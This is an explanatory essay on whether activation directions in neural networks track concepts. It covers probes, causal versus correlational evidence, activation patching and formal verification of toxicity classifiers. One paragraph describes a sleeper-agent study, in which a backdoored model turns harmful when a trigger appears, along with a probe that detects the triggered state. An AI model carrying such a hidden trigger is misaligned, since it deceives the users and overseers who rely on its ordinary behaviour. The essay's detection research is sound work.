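# Causal and correlational evidence that an activation direction tracks a concept

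## Activation bounds, concepts and the two kinds of evidence

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights fixed during training, then passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. The list computed at a chosen layer for an input x is the *activation* h(x). In a large language model, it has thousands of entries, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, who study what these internal numbers represent, therefore often look for *directions* instead. A direction is a vector w with as many entries as the activation. Researchers take it to stand for a concept when activations extend further along w in the presence of that concept.

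Formal verification, a separate field, produces mathematical proofs that the values a network computes stay within stated limits for a whole set of inputs. Such a proof could show that activations never reach far along a direction thought to track toxicity. Drawing a conclusion about toxicity from this bound also requires evidence that the direction tracks toxicity. That evidence may be correlational, from observing the network as it runs, or causal, from intervening on it.

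### Scores and probes

The *score* w·h(x) measures how far an activation h(x) reaches along a direction w. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and if w has length 1, it is exactly the activation's component along w. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the assumption behind this practice, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a direction can represent a concept and the score approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and it lists counterexamples.

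Suppose a layer has only two entries, and someone has labelled four comments by hand.

| Comment | Label | Activation | Score with w = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First insult | toxic | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Second insult | toxic | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Weather report | harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Recipe | harmless | (0, −1) | −0.8 |

The toxic activations average (4, 4) and the harmless ones (1, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). A cutoff of 3 separates the two groups. A new comment with activation (6, 1) scores 4.4, so the rule classes it as toxic.

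This rule is a simple *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts a concept from activations. More commonly, researchers fit a linear probe by gradual adjustment. The probe computes g(w·h(x) + b), where b is a constant and g, for a yes-or-no concept, converts the result into a probability. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error between the predictions and the labels. The network's own weights don't change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing needs labelled data, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label.

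Differences of averages also work on real language models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a harmful policy. The experimenters took pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in those dialogues, yet a random triggered prompt scored higher along the direction than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which is a reason for caution about naming this direction after a concept.

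### Bounds that cover a whole region

A *region* R is the set of inputs, or of activations, over which someone wants a property to hold. A *verified activation bound* is a proof that

w·h(x) ≤ c for every x in R,

where c is a chosen limit. The inequality can also run the other way, with a proof that the score never falls below c.

The two-entry example shows how a finite calculation can cover infinitely many cases. Let R be the set of activations whose first entry lies between 0 and 2 and whose second lies between −1 and 2. Both entries of w are positive, so the score is largest at (2, 2), where both entries of the activation are largest. The score there is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, so no activation in R can reach the cutoff of 3, whether or not anyone has observed it.

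When R is a set of inputs, a verifier must also account for every layer between the input and h(x), so it carries guaranteed ranges forward through the network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that CROWN, the leading family of verifiers, computes these ranges for each neuron and that users can extract them. The score is another weighted sum of those neurons, so a verifier can treat it as an extra output.

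Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, contrast testing, which checks one input, with verification, which looks for a counterexample anywhere in the input region and proves the property if it can show that none exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the same problem as a yes-or-no question about whether any permitted input leads to an output that the specification marks as unsafe.

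For images, a natural region is the set of pictures whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount. Text has no such obvious neighbourhood, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) defined their regions in activation space in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three toxicity classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, that compute a score from the last activation and flag a text when the resulting probability exceeds a threshold. They then drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 harmful texts and checked whether the classifier would flag every point in each box. On an ordinary test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, the Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful ones. But for all three classifiers, whichever way the boxes were drawn, they included points that the classifier would pass as harmless.

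A point in a box need not be the activation of any real sentence, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn their counterexamples back into text. But when they ran the classifiers on the texts from which they had built the boxes, some known harmful texts received probabilities of being harmful as low as 0.002 to 0.070. Some of the failures were therefore real, and a larger test would also have found them, but only the proof could have ruled out failures at points that no test would reach.

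### What the word "concept" refers to

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts. It can be something people have a name for, such as "a dog", or something they don't. The definition does not specify where a concept is located, and the meaning of a bound on a score depends on that location.

A concept can be a property of the input that doesn't depend on any network, such as whether a photograph contains wheels. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) wrote specifications using such concepts, for example that whenever an image classifier outputs "truck", wheels should be more strongly present in the image than ears. To make these specifications checkable, they used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to assign each image a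 strength for each concept. For wheels, they averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions about wheels and measured how closely the image's vector lines up with that average. They write that the strengths should ideally agree with human understanding. They support that agreement with statistics, but use logic to check whether a specification holds over a region.

A concept can also be a variable inside the model's computation. For example, a network might add three numbers by first adding two of them and then adding the third to the result. The partial sum is a variable that the rest of the computation depends on, although it appears in neither the input nor the output. Such variables need not match the ones a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood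 only after reverse-engineering the network.

The concept may instead describe the model's behaviour. Refusal is the standard example, where the label comes from whether the model's output declines a request or complies with it.

Everyday descriptions don't distinguish between a property of the input, the model's internal variable for that property, and the model's behaviour. These can differ in a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discourages. Suppose a user disguises a dangerous request as fiction and the model complies. The request is harmful, but the model does not refuse it. Inside the model, some variable for harmfulness may have taken a high value without leading to a refusal, or it may have stayed low. This prompt would have opposite labels in the training data for a probe of harmful requests and a probe of refusals. With enough such prompts, the two probes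 would learn different directions.

The choice of definition can change a certified result even when the network stays the same. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that certifies how likely a language model's responses are to satisfy a property. For toxicity, a response satisfies the property if Detoxify, a separate learned classifier, gives it a toxicity score no higher than a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 changed the number of prompts counted as risky for Llama-3.1-8B by 42 out of 318. Each certificate was sound for its own threshold. The guarantee does not cover responses that Detoxify misclassifies.

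### Seeing and doing

Researchers can use two kinds of evidence to test whether a direction tracks a concept. They collect *correlational evidence* by recording activations together with concept labels, without intervening on the network. They collect *interventional evidence* by changing the activation during a run, for instance by replacing it with one from another run, and observing what the network then does.

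Correlational and causal evidence correspond to the first two rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) calls the first rung association, or seeing. Its typical quantity is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. For example, sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second rung is intervention, or doing, and its typical quantity is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that someone has set x. For example, a shop might ask what would happen if it doubled its price. It can't answer this from old sales records, because the reasons for earlier price rises may also have affected demand. The third rung concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

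Correlational and causal evidence can differ even in a very small network. In this example, the network's activation has two entries, both equal to 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, and the network refuses to answer exactly when the second entry is 1. Half the comments are toxic. With the direction w = (1, 0), the score is the first entry. In recorded activations this score predicts refusal perfectly, with P(refusal | score = 1) = 1. But if we set the first entry to 1 for every comment and leave the second alone, the network still refuses only the toxic half, so P(refusal | do(score = 1)) = 0.5, the same as with no intervention. If we instead set the second entry to 1 for every comment, the network refuses them all. We could not learn which entry causes refusal from any number of recorded activations, because the two entries are always equal in them.

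Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general version of this. For almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one rung leave questions on the rungs above undetermined. They also note that someone who knows a system's mechanisms can compute the answer to any causal question about it. Doctors and economists rarely have that knowledge, but anyone with a network's weights does, and can also run any intervention on the network. The theorem rules out only getting causal knowledge of a network from records of activations and labels alone.

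Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to refusal. If an activation helps predict whether a model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is *decodable* from the layer, meaning that a classifier can recover it, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal. Supporting the second claim requires changing the activation and checking whether refusals change, and even a positive result holds only for the conditions tested.

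Reviews of the field agree that finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find. He cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) advised using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept. Barez and colleagues go further and list evaluating a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of the method. They do accept probes as detectors, as in the sleeper-agent experiment, which aimed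 to raise an alarm rather than explain the model.

The reviews agree, but research papers don't yet word their claims accordingly. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They sorted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" by the causal strength readers usually give them, so the figure measures wording more than error, and they attribute it to unsettled terminology. But wording matters for a certificate because it is most of what readers will see. The proof supports "the score along w stays below 3" but not "toxicity stays below 3".

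Given a proved bound on the score, then, what evidence entitles anyone to call it a bound on the concept?

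## Stating the claim: which premise links the score to the concept

The *linking premise* is the statement that connects a proved bound on the score to a conclusion about the concept. Upper and lower bounds need different linking premises, and evidence for one can be useless for the other.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the concept is either present or absent, and a verifier has proved that the score is at most c for every input in R. The hoped-for conclusion is that the concept is absent throughout R. Only an input in R where the concept is present could make this false, and because the bound covers all of R, that input's score would be at most c. An input where the concept is present but the score is at or below the limit is a *miss*. The argument therefore needs a premise that rules out misses:

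1. Score(x) ≤ c for every x in R (proved).
2. For every x in R, if the concept is present in x, then score(x) > c (linking premise).
3. The concept is absent from every x in R (conclusion).

The toxicity direction w = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example shows how the premise can fail. Scores were at most 2.8 in a region that includes the activation (1, 2). Suppose a sarcastic insult with no rude words has that activation. Its score is 2.2, which is within the bound, but the comment is toxic.

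A lower bound reverses the requirement. If the score is above c throughout R, the concept is present throughout R provided that R contains no *false alarms*, which are inputs where the concept is absent but the score is above c. For example, a harmless news report that quotes an insult might have the activation (4, 2) and score 4.0. Such an input would invalidate the inference from a lower bound, but not the inference from an upper bound.

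Accuracy counts both errors together, so it is a poor guide to either premise. A probe that makes ten errors on 1,000 texts is 99% accurate whether all ten are misses or all ten are false alarms. Someone relying on an upper bound has ten counterexamples in the first case and none in the second. (Estimating the rate of misses is a statistical problem of its own.)

The premise also concerns the limit that the verifier proved, which may differ from the probe's cutoff. For example, a toxic comment scoring 2.9 is a miss at the probe's cutoff of 3 but not at the proved limit of 2.8. A lower proved limit therefore leaves fewer possible misses.

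Once the bound holds on all of R, any input in R with the concept present is a miss, so the premise that R contains no misses is equivalent to the conclusion that the concept is absent from R. Checking inputs in R for toxicity would therefore support the conclusion directly, and the proof would add nothing. The proof helps only if the evidence for the premise comes from a wider class of inputs. For example, experimenters might collect many kinds of toxic comments, find that they all score above c, and infer that toxic comments in general do. They must then also argue that the generalisation extends to R. This is hard for the boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew in activation space, because a box can contain points that no text produces, and if toxicity is a property of texts, those points are neither toxic nor harmless.

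### Concepts that come in degrees

For a graded concept, let C(x) be a number, such as the average toxicity rating that a panel of readers gives a comment on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a straight-line formula recovers this rating from the score with an error of at most ε:

|C(x) − (α·score(x) + β)| ≤ ε for every x in R, with α > 0.

The rating can then exceed the formula's value by at most ε, so C(x) ≤ α·score(x) + β + ε. Because α is positive, the right-hand side grows with the score, and the score is at most c. Therefore

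C(x) ≤ αc + β + ε for every x in R.

With α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and ε = 1, the limit of 2.8 guarantees a rating of at most 5.7. The same steps turn a lower bound, score(x) ≥ c, into C(x) ≥ αc + β − ε. Each bound uses only half of the premise, so the upper bound holds even if the formula gives some comments much higher toxicity ratings than the readers do.

The number ε is the largest error anywhere in R. Regression doesn't normally give this number, because it usually minimises the average squared error on a sample. Suppose the formula is off by 0.3 on 999 comments and underrates one comment by 4 points. The average error is still about 0.3, but the guarantee has to rise from 5.7 to 8.7 to cover that comment.

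### Three networks that agree on the data

When the concept is the model's own behaviour, the premise linking the score to the concept depends on how the network computes its output. In the earlier two-entry network, the score predicted refusal perfectly but did not affect it. Three similar networks illustrate the consequences for upper and lower bounds.

Each network receives two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, s, measures how rude a comment's wording is, and the second, t, measures how hostile its meaning is. The activation copies them, so h1 = s and h2 = t. The output y measures how strongly the network tends to refuse, and the network refuses when y is above 0.5. In the available data, s = t in every example. A probe that reads only h1 and predicts "t > 0.5" exactly when h1 > 0.5 is therefore always right on these data, in all three networks.

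The three networks differ in the last step. The first computes y = h2, so the wording has no effect. The second computes y = max(h1, h2), so either rude wording or hostile meaning is enough for a refusal. The third computes y = min(h1, h2), so it refuses only when both are high. All three produce the same output on the data, because h1 and h2 are equal there.

Now let s and t vary freely, so that sarcastic insults (low s, high t) and quoted insults (high s, low t) can occur. Suppose a verifier has proved either h1 ≤ 0.3 or h1 ≥ 0.7 over some region, with no restriction on h2. The table shows what each bound implies about y. Its last two columns show the result of *activation patching*, which replaces h1 in one run with its value from another. The upward patch starts from the input (0.2, 0.2) and copies in h1 = 0.8, and the downward patch starts from (0.8, 0.8) and copies in h1 = 0.2.

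| Output | If h1 ≤ 0.3 | If h1 ≥ 0.7 | Patching h1 up | Patching h1 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h2 | y can be anything from 0 to 1 | y can be anything from 0 to 1 | y stays at 0.2 | y stays at 0.8 |
| y = max(h1, h2) | y can be anything from 0 to 1 | y ≥ 0.7 | y rises to 0.8 | y stays at 0.8 |
| y = min(h1, h2) | y ≤ 0.3 | y can be anything from 0 to 1 | y stays at 0.2 | y falls to 0.2 |

In the network that computes the maximum, a high h1 is *sufficient* for refusal but not *necessary*, because a sarcastic insult produces a refusal without it. This means that only the lower bound on h1 also holds for the output. In the network that computes the minimum, a high h1 is necessary but not sufficient, so only the upper bound holds for the output. Neither bound holds for the output in the network that ignores h1.

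An upper bound on a behaviour needs evidence that a high score is necessary for it, meaning that there are no misses (the behaviour never occurs without a high score). A lower bound needs evidence that a high score is sufficient, meaning that there are no false alarms (a high score never occurs without the behaviour).

Patching downward tests the upper bound, and patching upward tests the lower bound. An experimenter who only patches upward sees no change in either the network that ignores h1 or the one that computes the minimum, and might conclude that neither uses h1, even though the upper bound is guaranteed in the network that computes the minimum. Patching only downward would similarly fail to distinguish the network that ignores h1 from the one that computes the maximum. Both experiments are needed to distinguish all three networks.

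A bound on h1 may fail to rule out refusal even when patching h1 changes the output in both directions. Suppose a fourth network computes the average, y = (h1 + h2)/2. The upward patch raises y from 0.2 to 0.5 and the downward patch lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, so h1 affects the output. But with h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.9, the output is 0.6 and the network refuses. A proof that h1 ≤ 0.3 guarantees only that y ≤ 0.65, which does not exclude refusal.

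All of this assumes that s and t can differ. If they were equal for every input in R, both bounds would carry over in all four networks, including the one that does not use h1. The patched activation (0.2, 0.8) matters because a sarcastic insult would produce the same activation without patching. In a large model, it is much harder to know whether a patched activation corresponds to any real input.

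### When the concept is a property of the input

The requirement changes if the certificate is about the comment rather than what the network does with it. If the concept is rude wording, defined as s > 0.5, the score has no misses or false alarms at a limit of 0.5 in any of the networks, because h1 copies s. A bound of h1 ≤ 0.3 therefore guarantees mild wording, even in the network whose output never depends on h1.

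If the concept is hostile meaning (t > 0.5), the sarcastic insult is a miss in every network, including the one that computes the minimum, where h1 strongly affects the output. So for a property of the input, the model's use of a direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for the linking premise to hold. The premise depends on whether the score stays linked to the property across R.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *representation formation* (whether a property becomes linearly decodable from the activation) from *representation use* (whether the output depends on it). A bound on an input property relies on a claim about formation, and a bound on behaviour on one about use.

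Correlations like the one between s and t occur in real datasets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth in the original data but did not reliably match it once negated statements were added.

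Experimenters can easily add negations, but they have more trouble removing other correlations because they can only label statements whose truth is already settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, among such statements, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could learn one of these other properties and still pass every test based on the labels.

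### When the concept is a variable inside the model

A certificate might instead concern the model's own variable for toxicity. This requires some account of what makes an activation represent toxicity. In machine learning, people often call any internal activity a representation, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for internal entities that stand for something else, such as Paris or cats. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this philosophical notion into tests. She proposed three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property while it performs a task:

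- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding counts the information criterion as met if someone can train a probe whose average loss on new examples is below some threshold. She justifies this using the *mutual information* between the property Z and the activation h, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty left afterward. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus that loss.

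That guarantee is only about an average, so it is weaker than a linking premise. Suppose half of all comments are toxic, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe always gives 97% probability to its answer and is right 97% of the time. Its expected loss is about 0.19 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.8 of the possible 1 bit of information, even though the probe is wrong about 3% of comments.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, Harding proposes an *ablation*, a change to the activation that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property while leaving probes for other properties nearly unaffected. If the model does use it, its output should get worse in the expected way. For example, a model completing "the man with the children" might give 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the ablation removes information about whether the subject is singular, the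 split should move towards 50–50. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not count, because the model would still treat the subject as singular. Nobody can check every probe or every other property, and Harding presents the test as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

Harding illustrates the test for misrepresentation with an invented example in which the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, and edits the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the researcher's explanation. Harding includes this criterion because representations should help to explain a model's failures as well as its successes.

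Philosophers disagree about whether this third criterion belongs on the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." Their test creates a mistake rather than repairing one, as Harding's does. An experimenter patches information from an input that has the property into the activation of one that lacks it, then checks whether the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the second input as having the property. This resembles the upward patch in the toy networks, so a positive result is evidence about sufficiency but provides little evidence about whether an upper bound on behaviour would hold.

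Herrmann and Levinstein consider the criterion redundant when the property is truth. They argue that any representation of truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value, and that testing whether the model uses the representation already involves switching those values and observing the effect.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that misrepresentation needn't be part of the definition of representation, because it explains nothing on its own. Success and failure also depend on how a system uses a representation. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect map, while someone who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost every time. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys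 between any two points in the city.

The dispute depends partly on what "information" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representation required information in this strict sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. For example, a high score that carried the information "this comment is toxic" could never be a false alarm. But a successful probe shows only a statistical association, which allows both false alarms and misses.

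Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise a further difficulty, about misrepresentation, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose a network almost always behaves as if it had a variable for whether two faces show the same expression, but one mismatched pair puts it into the state it normally enters for matching pairs. We would naturally say that the network has misrepresented that pair, but a slightly more complicated description that makes an exception for the pair would fit the network perfectly and imply no mistake. They conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if there is some reason to prefer the less accurate description, such as its simplicity.

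If the model's variable for toxicity can be wrong, a certificate that the variable stays low limits only what the model represents as toxic. It doesn't cover toxic comments that the model fails to represent that way, such as a sarcastic insult. Saying that the direction represents something narrower, such as overt insults, would avoid attributing a mistake to the model, but the certificate would then cover only overt insults and still exclude the sarcastic one. Meeting all three of Harding's criteria would justify speaking of the model's representation of toxicity, but a claim about toxic comments would still need a premise linking that representation to whether comments are toxic.

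### Naming the quantity

Joshi and colleagues argue that every claim about a model's internals should specify the exact quantity it is about. Statisticians call this an *estimand*, the quantity whose exact value would answer the question being asked. "This direction encodes refusal" doesn't specify one, since it could be a claim on any of the three rungs of Pearl's ladder.

A claim should also come with an *intervention class*, the set of changes to the model that the claim covers, and an *equivalence class*, the set of hypotheses that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the latter with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up doesn't reveal which, but a magnet does. Likewise, observations with s = t leave all three toy networks in one equivalence class. The upward patch separates out the network that computes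 the maximum, and the downward patch distinguishes the other two.

For an upper bound on behaviour, the quantity of interest is the number of misses in R, and it has to be zero. The quantity that patching experiments usually report is different. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment shows that

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

where h_S is the part of the activation under study, h̃ is the value that the experimenter puts in its place, and E is an average over prompts x. In words, the edit changes the average behaviour. Papers often then describe the edited part as *the* mechanism of the behaviour, which implies that the behaviour needs it and that no other part could do the same job. The average supports neither.

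Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions on all 100 prompts in a test, and lowering the score stops it on 90 of them. The average effect is very large, but the model still gives the instructions on the other ten prompts despite a low score. If any real input in R produces activations like those on the ten prompts, a proved upper bound on the score will not prevent the behaviour on that input.

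Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim that, for a given prompt, removing the component would have changed the output. They place this claim on the third rung of Pearl's ladder and say that it requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. An experimenter can rerun a single prompt with the component removed, but covering every prompt in R is harder. As a practical step, they endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to test in both directions, by restoring a component in a run where the behaviour is missing and by disrupting it in a run where the behaviour occurs. These correspond to the upward and downward patches in the toy networks. Published tests of necessity usually take the second approach, removing a direction to see whether the behaviour survives.

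Some interpretability researchers would object that the work doesn't need this much precision. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should choose measurable proxy tasks relevant to their ultimate goal and judge methods by success on those. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy justifies a broader conclusion only to the extent that it rules out explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail on the real goal. For someone choosing between monitoring tools, good results on realistic proxies may well be enough. The objection is weaker for a verified bound, which is meant to cover untested inputs. For example, detecting hostile comments in the data where s = t looks like a reasonable proxy, and the probe on h1 would pass it perfectly in all three networks, but h1 ≤ 0.3 rules out refusal in only one of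 them.

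## Proving the bound, and what the proof leaves to interpretation

A verifier works only with numbers, so people have to supply the concept. They can name the score, calling the component along w "toxicity", or name the region, calling a box of activations "toxic prompts". Each name needs a separate premise linking the score or region to the concept.

### The lowest corner of a box

The toxicity classifiers that Kezins and colleagues verified end in a linear layer followed by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For an activation h, the output is

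f(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and the classifier flags the text if f(h) exceeds a threshold τ. Because σ always rises with z, the activation with the lowest value of z = w·h + b in a region also has the lowest probability. In a box, each entry h_i ranges from a lower limit l_i to an upper limit u_i independently of the others, so the verifier can minimise each term w_i h_i separately. A positive weight calls for the lower limit and a negative weight for the upper one:

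z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

If σ(z_min) > τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. The computation grows in proportion to the number of entries. The result is exact because z_min is the value at a corner of the box, and if the test fails, that corner is a counterexample.

The earlier direction w = (0.6, 0.8) with its cutoff of 3 corresponds to b = −3 and τ = 0.5. Suppose four known toxic comments have the activations (6, 1), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (1, 6). Their scores run from 4.4 to 5.8, so the classifier flags them all. In the smallest ordinary box around them, both entries range from 1 to 6. Its lowest corner is (1, 1), where z_min = 0.6 + 0.8 − 3 = −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. This is below τ, so the proof fails even though all four comments score well above the cutoff.

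The four points lie in a narrow diagonal band, so most of the box is empty. Kezins and colleagues reduce the empty space by rotating the box, a technique that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe in detail. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the directions along which the data vary most, and the sides of the box then follow those directions. In the example they are the two diagonals, so the box limits the sum p = h1 + h2 and the difference q = h1 − h2. (Dividing both by √2 would make this an exact rotation and give the same result.) The sums run from 7 to 8 and the differences from −5 to 5. The score 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 is equal to 0.7p − 0.1q, so

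z_min = 0.7 × 7 − 0.1 × 5 − 3 = 1.4,

which gives a probability of 0.80. The classifier flags everything in the rotated box.

Both boxes are labeled "toxic", but the label can be wrong. The unrotated box contains (2, 1), the activation of the harmless weather report in the earlier table. The classifier correctly passes it, but verification counts this as a failure.

The certificate also depends on which comments the experimenters collected. The sarcastic insult at (1, 2) has a sum of 3. Including it among the known toxic comments lowers z_min to 2.1 − 0.5 − 3 = −1.4, so the certificate no longer holds. If the experimenters didn't collect it, the certificate still holds, but the insult lies outside the box and the classifier misses it.

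### What the boxes around toxic prompts contained

Kezins and colleagues took their 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. They tried a single box around all the activations and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. Lowering the thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 did not remove the counterexamples described earlier.

We can tell without calculating z_min that the single box contains a counterexample, because the box contains every activation used to build it, including those of harmful texts that the classifier had passed.

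The experimenters also tested how well the boxes captured harmful activations. They built the boxes from 9,900 of the texts and checked where the activations of another 100 harmful texts and 100 harmless ones fell. The box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the held-out harmful activations. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one). Even a successful proof over this box would have left out more than three quarters of the toxic texts from the same collection.

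Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure to how widely Llama's harmful activations are dispersed, but much of it follows from the number of dimensions alone. Along one dimension, a new value is equally likely to take any rank among itself and 9,900 earlier values from the same source. Only the highest and lowest ranks are outside the earlier range, so the probability of falling outside is 2/9,901. A new Llama activation is inside the box only if it stays within the range in all 4,096 dimensions. If the dimensions varied independently, the chance of that would be (1 − 2/9,901)^4,096, or about 44%. For the 768 dimensions of the standard GPT-2 model, the same formula gives 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured. A box can therefore leave out much of a class even when the new texts are just like the old ones.

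Using smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to 28% at best, and precision dropped from 89% to about 64% because more harmless texts fell inside them. GPT-2's single box caught most of the harmful texts, but its precision was only 56%, so it also contained many harmless ones. A proof that GPT-2 flags everything in this box would prove that it wrongly flags those harmless texts.

### A probability in place of a guarantee

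Kezins and colleagues also tried a softer specification, in which they modelled the harmful activations as a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points) and calculated how much of the modelled probability lies above the threshold. If a cloud has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z = w·h + b is also Gaussian, with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The threshold on z is ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 0 when τ = 0.5. If z then has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.2, the threshold lies 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, and about 89% of the cloud lies above it.

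The table compares this coverage with the share of 100 harmful test texts that each classifier flagged. Both columns use the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives on the test texts.

| Classifier | AUC | Threshold | Harmful test texts flagged | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.80 | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.96 | 0.48 | 86% | 55% |

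The two percentages should be similar if the clouds describe toxic texts well. They differ by 31 points for BERT and 20 for Llama, which are large gaps even for a test of only 100 texts. Choosing the thresholds on those same texts inflates the detection rates somewhat, but the clouds probably also fit badly. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between entries because estimating them all would have taken far more than 10,000 texts.

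Coverage can also look too good. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13, the lowest score of any harmful test text, raised its coverage from 55% to 100%. But one of the 10,000 texts used to fit the cloud scores 0.070, below the new threshold, and would still get through. The calculation is exact for the fitted cloud, and the 100%, which is rounded, describes only that cloud.

### Specifications written in concept words

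Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had put concepts into the property to be proved. They defined a small logical language, Con_spec, with two basic statements about an image x. The statement predict(x, c) means that the classifier outputs class c, and >(x, con1, con2) means that concept con1 is stronger in x than concept con2. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not". The requirement that trucks should have wheels rather than ears becomes

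predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

The comparison is meaningful only given a map, *rep*, from each concept name to a function that assigns every image a number. Mangal and colleagues use the CLIP strength described earlier, which is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept's average caption vector. A specification is therefore true or false only relative to a classifier, a choice of *rep* and a set B of images.

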